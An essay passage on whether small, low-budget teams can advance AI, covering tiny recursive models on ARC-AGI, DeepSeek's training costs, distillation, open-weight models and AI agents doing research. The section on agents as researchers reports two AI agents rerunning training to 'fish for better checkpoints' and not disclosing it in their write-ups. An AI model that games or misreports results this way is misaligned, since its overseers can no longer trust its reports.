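In July 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed, the first author of the robot paper, left to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need new ideas rather than tweaks. Keen's robot had learned partly by replaying stored experience, whereas Oak Lab wants its programs to learn from each moment as it happens, without storing it. Its long-term goal, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (BetaKit, 2026), is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

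An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At the same efficiency, 20 watts would power about 10¹³ operations per second, enough to update every parameter of such a network roughly twice a second. Storing the network would take the memory of 25 H100s. So Oak Lab needs either much better chips or an algorithm that leaves most of the network idle at any moment, as the brain does.

Sequoia, one of Keen's backers, then helped lead Oak Lab's first funding round. BetaKit reported in December that the investors had not disclosed the amount. Keen has lost its most famous researcher and has three or four years left before its own deadline. It has contributed a tool and a useful warning about delays. That fits the mildest claim about small teams and is roughly what we would expect given Carmack's own odds.

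### Seven million parameters

The small networks of 2025 came closer to rivalling the large labs' models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

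In June 2025 Sapient, a small company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million parameters, learned from about a thousand puzzles and solved about 40 per cent of a public ARC-AGI-1 test set, more than several leading LLMs. In October Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, did better with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler design a quarter of HRM's size, described in *Less is More* (2025).

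An LLM writes its answer one fragment at a time and can't take a fragment back. TRM drafts the whole answer at once and then revises it. It works with three blocks of numbers: the question *x*, the current answer *y*, and a scratchpad *z* that holds its working. A single network of only two layers does everything:

1. It updates the scratchpad six times. Each time, the network reads *x*, *y* and *z* and produces a new *z*.
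2. It updates the answer once, reading *y* and *z* and producing a new *y*. The question is missing from the input this time, and from that the network can tell which of its two jobs to do.
3. It repeats steps 1 and 2 twice more.
4. In training, the program compares *y* with the correct answer and uses backpropagation to adjust the network. To save memory, it traces the error back only through the last of the three repetitions.
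5. It keeps the improved *y* and *z* and starts again from step 1, for up to 16 rounds. The network also learns to judge whether its answer is right, so that training can move on early to another puzzle.

In each round, TRM passes the data through its two layers 21 times, giving an effective depth of 42 layers, or 672 over 16 rounds. It reuses the same few million parameters in every pass. An ordinary network of the same depth and width would need hundreds of times as many parameters, and with only about a thousand puzzles to learn from, it would probably memorise them.

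HRM works in a similar way but has two networks of four layers each, which Sapient compared to slow and fast processes in the brain. To save memory, HRM's designers traced the error back through only the last two steps. They justified this with a theorem that applies once the repeated steps have settled on values that no longer change, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's values had not settled. Tracing the error through a full repetition instead raised TRM's score on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent. Using one network instead of two raised the score on the same test by five points, and using two layers instead of four raised it by eight.

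| | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM, Sudoku version | 5 million | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | – | – | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | Undisclosed | – | – | 66.7% | 16.0% |

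Training TRM for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s, which comes to less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour. TRM beat DeepSeek R1 on every test in the table, though R1 has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters. Grok 4 beat TRM comfortably but cost about a million times as much to train.

The comparison slightly favors the small models because TRM and HRM were trained on these exact kinds of puzzle, and the LLMs mostly were not. Still, the results show that solving puzzles like these does not require an enormous model.

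### What produced the gains

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a yearly contest on Chollet's puzzles, studied which parts of HRM mattered to its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first reports a test on puzzles that nobody outside the foundation could have trained on. HRM solved 32 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 set, for $148.50 of computing. This was down from 41 per cent on the public set, but cheating or bad luck would have caused a much larger drop. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved 2 per cent, which the foundation did not consider meaningful progress.

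The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed very little. An ordinary Transformer of the same size, substituted without any tuning, scored within about five points of the original. Most of the gain came from the outer loop of drafting and revising, which Sapient's paper had hardly discussed. Allowing one revision instead of none added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered more during training than afterwards. A model trained with many revisions scored over 15 points higher even when it answered in a single pass.

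The foundation also found that HRM mostly learns each puzzle's rule separately, by adjusting its parameters in training, and carries over rather little from one puzzle to the next. This limits what we can conclude about reasoning. When HRM answers, it gets only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle. It must already have learned which rule goes with that label by training on the puzzle's example pairs, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was not in its training set. When the researchers trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, and left out the other 560 puzzles, it still solved 31 per cent.

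TRM uses the same kind of labels, so it has the same limit. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) noted that it was still unclear how much of TRM's score came from its design and how much from extra computation or assumptions suited to these puzzles. One reason for doubt is that TRM chooses its final answer by majority vote among its answers to up to a thousand rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each puzzle.

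Later results make the recursive design look less essential. Mithil Vakde, an engineering-physics graduate in Bangalore, trained a small Transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports the same score as TRM for about a nine-hundredth of the cost. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu had already solved 20 per cent of the puzzles with networks of 76,000 parameters, training a new one for each puzzle in about twenty minutes. These systems all learn from the test puzzles' own examples, which seems to have mattered more than any particular network.

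### A puzzle solver is not a general system

TRM can't hold a conversation, write a program or read the instructions for a puzzle. Its design also doesn't transfer easily from one kind of puzzle to another. The version that did best on Sudoku replaces one component with a simpler one, and when Jolicoeur-Martineau trained that version on mazes, it solved none of them.

It is unclear whether TRM could lead to something more general. The transformer also began with a narrow job, translation, but it got better as people made it bigger, and its advantage over older designs grew with compute. TRM got worse with more layers, and worse still with a mixture-of-experts design. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network overfits when it has so few examples, in which case more data might fix the problem. She had no theory of why recursion helps so much, and said that somebody would need to work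 out scaling laws. Until then, TRM is evidence that a small team can find a surprising method, but not that the method matters for AGI.

Researchers tried variations on TRM in 2026. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* swapped in a newer type of layer, and others analysed the mathematics of the loop. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists half a dozen more variations, including GRAM, which turns TRM into a generative model. That addresses one of the gaps Jolicoeur-Martineau had named, since TRM can give only one answer to a question that may have several. Much of this work still concerns Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles.

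The larger models meanwhile left the small ones far behind on ARC-AGI-2:

| System | Date | Score | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | October 2025 | 7.8% | Under $600 to train |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | Late 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| Frieder's contest entry | December 2026 | 87.2% | Four small data-centre chips for 12 hours |
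| Yi-Chia Chen, winner of the 2026 contest | December 2026 | 91.3% | Contest hardware, offline |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, but the trend is clear enough. ARC Prize (2025) notes that NVARC used parts based on TRM, so the small network made some contribution to the winner. Chen's score in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in Faisal (2026), won the contest's grand prize. Three other teams also passed the prize's 85 per cent threshold.

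Whether these contest entries count as low-budget achievements depends on which costs are included. They run on cheap hardware without the internet, and Chen competed under one name against whole teams. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open LLM with 176 billion parameters, 25,000 times as many as TRM. A large company had paid to train that LLM. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single idea.

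In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a cheaper approach that uses no neural network. Their program searches for short rules and solves 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.5 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

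The large models' high scores also warrant some caution. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned ARC or the colours to it. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, but ARC Prize could not say how much this helped.

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests solvers on small games without explaining the rules or the goal. TRM as published could not attempt it, since it answers fixed questions and doesn't act. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. The best offline contest entry scored 72.6 per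 cent.

### Counting the attempts that left no trace

People who argue that a small team could make major progress toward AGI cite TRM and Muon but rarely mention the projects that produced nothing. For the ARC contests, we can at least count the entrants. In 2024, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries, according to ARC Prize (2024), and in 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154. The 2025 contest drew 90 papers, of which TRM's won first prize.

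If the average team in 2025 put in one person-month, all the teams together put in about 120 person-years. TRM, the famous result, cost under $600 to train, but at $200,000 per person-year the teams' combined work would be worth about $24 million, more than Carmack raised. The effort wasn't wasted, because the teams produced other good work and many of them took part for fun. But the cost per success across all entrants, roughly 40,000 times TRM's training cost, is relevant to anyone planning a career on the strength of TRM.

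The TRM paper describes five ideas that didn't work. Researchers seldom publish their failed ideas, and people working alone at home rarely publish anything. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, counted 45 AGI projects in 2017, and he and two colleagues counted 72 in 2020. Both counts include the big labs and leave out anyone without a website.

Failures by small projects are weaker evidence than they seem if each project had only a small chance of success. If 50 serious small projects each had Carmack's 2 per cent chance, the probability that all of them would fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, so 50 failures would not be surprising. With 500 such projects, the probability falls to 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 25,000, and we would have to conclude that the true odds were much lower. Nobody knows which number of projects is nearer the truth, and those begun in 2001 on slow computers surely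 had worse odds than Carmack's. The record rules out a good chance for a capable small team, say one in five, but we can't use it to distinguish a 2 per cent chance from 0.2 per cent.

Whether these projects succeeded depends on what counts as success. If only AGI counts, then on a strict definition every project so far has failed, including those at the frontier labs. If useful ideas count, TRM and Muon are successes, and Keen's robot is a modest one. Influence is harder to measure. Shane Legg worked for Goertzel at Webmind before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and he and Demis Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had organised. Neither Webmind nor the institute came anywhere near AGI, but both helped DeepMind, which might. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, partly to get more computing power.

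## Building on what the large labs have paid for

A small group can improve a large model without first training one. Companies publish the parameters of some very expensive models, rent out others by the word, and sometimes explain how they made them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1, and newspapers reported that it had cost $6 million. That figure, which many people took as a sign that the large labs were wasting their money, is accurate but covers only the final training.

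### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

R1 is a version of V3, an LLM with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek released a month before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of V3's final training by multiplying the hours DeepSeek's chips spent on it by a rental price of $2 an hour. A later version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) does the same for the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

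| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The cost DeepSeek reported for V3 is consistent with the model's size and training data, although sceptics accused the company of hiding the true cost. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each word fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule, that takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.3 million chip-hours, slightly less than DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI concluded in early 2025 that the figures for V3 were, if anything, high for a model of that design. It estimated that R1's extra training cost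 about $1 million, which turned out to be more than three times the actual cost.

V3's $6 million price was also fairly close to the existing trend. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, only seven times as much, and V3 came out 21 months later. If methods become three times more efficient each year, the cost of matching an old model falls about sevenfold in that time. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did beat the trend, but by much less than the headlines implied. The gap looks larger in Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, which compares the $6 million with the hundreds of millions that OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4.

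DeepSeek said that its cost figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. The R1 paper mentions promising trials on a model with 30 billion parameters, but doesn't give their cost.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, and that the servers cost $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. DeepSeek had only about 150 employees, but it reportedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 or R1, because DeepSeek also used the chips to serve customers and train other models, and shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which used them for trading. Still, the estimate works out to $32,000 per chip, so the 2,048 chips that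 trained V3 would have cost about $66 million to buy.

The most useful figure is probably somewhere in between. Two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, used 12.3 and 22.6 per cent of their development compute for final training runs. If DeepSeek's share was similar, developing V3 and R1 used $26 million to $48 million worth of compute. Although that is cheap for models of this quality, it is still expensive for a small team.

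"Money has never been the problem for us," said DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). He said the problem was American bans on the export of advanced chips. In October 2026 DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reported that DeepSeek would spend the money on training, computing power and hiring. So DeepSeek had few people and a lot of money, like McCarthy's laboratory, though on a far larger scale.

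DeepSeek did use that money well. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took eleven times as many chip-hours as training V3, and the model was no better. DeepSeek also benefited from following other labs. As Epoch AI points out, if most of a lab's spending goes on exploration, a competitor that learns what worked can get the same results for a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had announced o1 four months before R1 appeared. It kept the method secret, but other labs then knew that training a model to reason was worth trying.

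### Why the last step was cheap

The extra training for R1 was only 5 per cent of the $5.87 million. DeepSeek gave the model questions with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and repeated this procedure:

1. The model writes many answers to the same question, say 64.
2. A program gives each correct answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0.
3. The program subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
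4. Training then makes the answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

If 16 of the 64 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 64 are wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. The starting model therefore matters a great deal, and Epoch AI judged that having one as good as V3 was most of the difficulty.

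DeepSeek spent $294,000 training R1 from V3, and the improvement was large for that amount. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems and R1 solved 80 per cent. DeepSeek published the parameters of both models, so anyone who wants to try a different last step can start from V3 without spending the $5.6 million it cost to train.

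### Distillation, and a reasoning model for $14

An even cheaper method is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). In its simplest form, the teacher writes out its reasoning for a set of questions, someone discards the responses with wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest as ordinary text. A student can learn more from each example if it also trains on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word fragment, but companies that rent out their models rarely reveal all of these probabilities.

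DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples to train R1, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and reused them to train smaller open models. The examples contain 4.3 billion word fragments. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on them twice takes about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $500 of compute. DeepSeek's model of that size solved more than half of the AIME problems, while V3, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters, did not.

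In the same month Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, made a reasoning model called s1 for much less. They gathered 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. They kept 1,000, selected for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about seven chip-hours, or $14.

They could also make s1 reason for longer by having their program add the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, after which it often found a mistake. The AIME test has only 30 problems. The model they had started with solved 8 of them (27 per cent), and s1 solved 17 (57 per cent).

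The $14 doesn't include the cost of training the starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, on as many as 18 trillion word fragments. At the same chip prices, that training would cost nearly $5 million, about 350,000 times as much as the step that made s1. A thousand worked examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so they mostly trained Qwen to work through problems at greater length, using what it had already learned.

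Experiments that cost tens of dollars are now common. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports training small models to summarise a chain of reasoning so that another model can continue it. Each training run took 8 to 18 H100-hours, which cost $16 to $36.

For someone deciding what to work on, the relevant cost of s1 is $14, because Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen and released it for free. But s1 is no evidence that AI could have reached this point without large budgets. Nearly all research builds on earlier work that somebody else paid for, but a model like Qwen, unlike Newton's laws, needs replacing every six months or so. A group that works this way therefore depends on some company continuing to train better models and share them.

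Distillation by itself also won't put a small group ahead. A student model trained only to imitate will usually end up somewhat worse than its teacher, and s1 remained well behind R1. The companies that own the teacher models can make copying harder, and Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have kept its models' full reasoning secret for this reason. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had done so anyway, and expected the labs to start checking who their customers were.

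### Programs written around commercial models

A small group can also leave the model's parameters alone and write a program that uses the model better. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of coloured-grid puzzles, individuals and small firms repeatedly took first place this way. These are results from ARC Prize's public leaderboard, where entrants may use any commercial model:

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
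|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | July 2025 | 16% | $2 |
| Eric Pang, using Grok 4 | September 2025 | 26% | $4 |
| Jeremy Berman, using Grok 4 | September 2025 | 29% | $30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | November 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 45% | $77 |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Johan Land, using GPT-5.2 and others | January 2026 | 73% | $39 |
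| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | February 2026 | 85% | $14 |

Berman's program prompts the model to describe a puzzle's rule in plain English, tests many descriptions on the puzzle's examples, and has the model revise the best ones. Pang's system keeps a library of short programs that worked on earlier puzzles and gives them to the model as hints for later ones. Poetiq, a start-up of about six people, used a similar loop of proposing, checking and revising. At $30 per puzzle, a full run of the 120-puzzle test costs $3,600, which one enthusiast can afford.

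These programs helped the same models score a good deal higher. Berman nearly doubled Grok 4's score, though at fifteen times the cost. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro beat Berman's score without a special program, for less than a dollar a puzzle. Land's lead lasted about a month. The ideas may still be useful, because the same program can often use the next model, but first place went back to a company that trains its own models.

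The large labs can write such programs too. According to the newsletter *Research Agents Miss the Research* (2026), OpenAI said it tripled GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games, by fixing the program around the model. A published score can therefore be well below what the model can achieve, and an outsider with a few thousand dollars has a real chance of finding the capability it missed.

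### How far behind the free models are

Changing a model's parameters freely, rather than just writing programs around it, requires open weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On a broad index of abilities in early December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

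The gap varies with the kind of work:

| What is compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Broad index, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Broad index, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated the third figure from METR's measurements. It means the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. The fourth is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these figures compare publicly available models, and the large labs have often had better ones in private for some time.

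For most experiments, a model three to six months old is good enough. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that the leading Chinese open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic earns most of its money. They thought nobody had done economically valuable work with R1, an earlier open model. A researcher with a new idea about reasoning or memory can therefore test it on a model close to the frontier, which was impossible when GPT-4 came out.

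Models that are free to download can still be expensive to run. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Storing them at two bytes each would fill the memory of 28 H100s, which together rent for $56 an hour even when the model is idle. Mozilla also found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with a full account of the training data, so outsiders can modify these models but can't rebuild them. If companies stopped publishing weights, small groups would keep the models they already had but gradually fall further behind.

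### One person with many agents

Small groups lack people as well as chips. AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out its own steps on a computer, might now do the work of the missing people. Karpathy (2026) released autoresearch, a small project to try this on a single graphics chip. An agent edits the code that trains a small LLM, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether it improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. The person writes the agent's instructions in English and doesn't edit the code.

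At twelve experiments an hour, the agent can run about a hundred overnight, for roughly $16 of chip time plus the cost of the agent itself. After about 700 experiments over two days, Karpathy reported some twenty improvements. These improvements also worked on a larger model, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This 11 per cent gain is useful, especially since Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. But the agent improved one number on a task that someone else had set up, which is the easiest kind of research to automate.

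Other projects have tried harder problems. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes agents that worked for a month on models of living cells. The campaign cost $7,703, of which $4,040 was for chips and most of the rest for DeepSeek's models. A human researcher costs about $17,000 a month at the $200,000 a year assumed earlier. The agents still needed a person to direct them.

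How much expertise that person needs is unclear. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes this case but warns that such accounts can hide the expertise that went into training the model, choosing the problem and checking the answer. Sumner also worked for the company that owned the model.

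### Two tests of agents as researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could take over a whole project. They gave an agent the research question from each of the unpublished papers of two groups of researchers, then asked those researchers to grade its work as they would a conference submission. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and a separate allowance of chips.

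The AI program did all the engineering without help, but both of its papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, then abandoned them after tests on small, artificial datasets. In both projects, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. When other AI programs criticised its drafts, it added caveats instead of improving the experiments. It also left more than half of the credit unspent.

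Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. If these results are typical, an agent can do the engineering for a lone researcher, but the researcher still has to notice when a project isn't making progress.

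In October, Epoch AI gave the agents a clearer target. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two agents to invent a training method to match a human one published too recently for them to have seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $6,000, and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after a correction for slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

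Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither disclosed this properly in its write-up. Such misreporting is a bigger problem for one person than for a large lab, because one person doesn't have time to check a hundred agents' results.

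The agents seem to have trouble carrying out research ideas, not only coming up with them. Newer models that had learned about the human method from their training data still failed to match it fully, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the original paper.

The models are improving quickly, however. When Prime Intellect ran agents without internet access on its version of the NanoGPT contest, Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the others. They chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and were less easily misled by chance results, though none of the agents found a fundamentally new method. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported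 that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The failures of July and October may not last long, but they hadn't gone away by the end of the year.

Better organisation can also get more from a fixed budget. In *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta had agents test changes to a small LLM on 2 to 5 per cent of its training data, and run the full training only for changes that had passed several tests that used less compute. This produced 13 successful changes, the best of which raised accuracy by 2.5 per cent. With the same amount of compute, testing every idea with full training produced no successful changes. A complete search took thousands of chip-hours, which a small company could pay for. But small tests can mislead agents as well as people. In another experiment in the study, the best designs for a reinforcement-learning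 method did slightly worse than the original on new coding problems.

### Large labs can run the same agents

A large lab can use thousands of agents to do anything that one person can do with ten. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of work.

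OpenAI hasn't published the cost. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested used at most about $10 of credit an hour, and at that rate, running 10,000 agents for 88 hours would cost up to $9 million. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because agents vary greatly in how much text they produce. Someone with $10,000 could run about eleven agents for the same time. OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, and 1 per cent of that would keep about 5,700 such agents running all year.

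More agents don't always help. Ten thousand agents that all abandon the same good idea after ten hours are no better than one. They help most when a computer can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof, because then only one agent has to succeed. Even on Navier–Stokes, a small team did very well. In November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a heavily AI-assisted proof of the harder case, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished work by the pair, which OpenAI denies having seen. The pair had the right idea and an excellent model, though Alpöge worked for the company that made it.

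With AI agents, one person can now do far more than before, which makes a useful contribution more likely. But agents also let anyone with enough money buy almost any amount of research labour. A brilliant person used to have an advantage that a lab couldn't match just by spending more, and that advantage shrinks as agents get better. People with good judgement can use agents to great effect while agents still lack it, but if agents acquire it too, whoever can pay for the most agents and experiments will have the advantage.

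The labs and governments also control who gets the best models. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from public use under an American export-control order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after less than three weeks. A small group that relied on it could have switched to an open model, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded it, but that model would have been several months behind.

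## Why small research groups raise billions

Some of the people who argue most strongly that AI needs new ideas have also raised the most money to look for them. Ilya Sutskever thinks research requires some compute but not the largest amount, and his company has raised at least about $7 billion. Founders have several reasons to accept a billion dollars, and only some of them concern the cost of making a discovery. These large sums therefore don't by themselves show that a person without money has little chance.

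### How OpenAI came to want billions

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that depended on donors, mainly Elon Musk. In February 2016 Sutskever, one of its founders, emailed Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He thought top researchers would supply the ideas and that large clusters of chips mattered less. OpenAI (2024) published this email while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

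In June 2017, Sutskever wrote that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until shortly before then, a company with many chips could run many experiments at once but could not make one large experiment go faster, so a university lab could compete with Google. Then several groups learned to split a single training run among hundreds of chips. Each chip processes some of the examples, and the chips combine the resulting adjustments to the model. This made it possible to run an experiment a hundred times larger in the same time, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

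A month later he added that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He argued that researchers lose track of what they were doing if an experiment takes longer, and use a bigger model if it takes less time, so hardware limits which discoveries they make in practice. He still thought that AGI needed several missing ideas, but he expected researchers to find them once their machines were fast enough.

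He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million a year to run. In the same email, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI has since committed about five times that amount to compute for 2026 alone.

In November 2017 another founder, Greg Brockman, wrote in his private journal that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces the entry, which also records Musk's warning that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion the founders eventually wanted. Musk testified that he gave roughly $38 million in all, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat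 With Musk*, although he had first pledged $1 billion.

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, after the others refused to give him control or merge it into Tesla. That December he told them they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose investors could earn a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and people who hoped to own shares had a reason to conclude that they needed investors. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports from the trial that the two sides still dispute how large a part profit played in the change. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. But both sides agreed about the cost, and Brockman's journal is good evidence because he wasn't writing it for investors. It suggests that the founders expected to need billions later,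 but not yet.

OpenAI's most valuable idea required little computation at first. In June 2018 OpenAI published the first GPT, which it had trained for a month on eight graphics chips, a computation that would cost about $115 today. When Sam Altman reported progress to Musk that December, he described work on video games and robot hands before he mentioned language. In hindsight, OpenAI could have found its main product without a big cluster, but it needed the cluster to make the product useful. It also needed money to try games, robots and language at once, because its leaders did not know which would succeed.

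### A few dozen people and a billion dollars

Many researchers have since left large labs to start companies, often called neolabs, that put research before products. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites one count of more than 40 neolabs that had together raised over $40 billion since 2024. A narrower count included 29 neolabs that had raised $23 billion.

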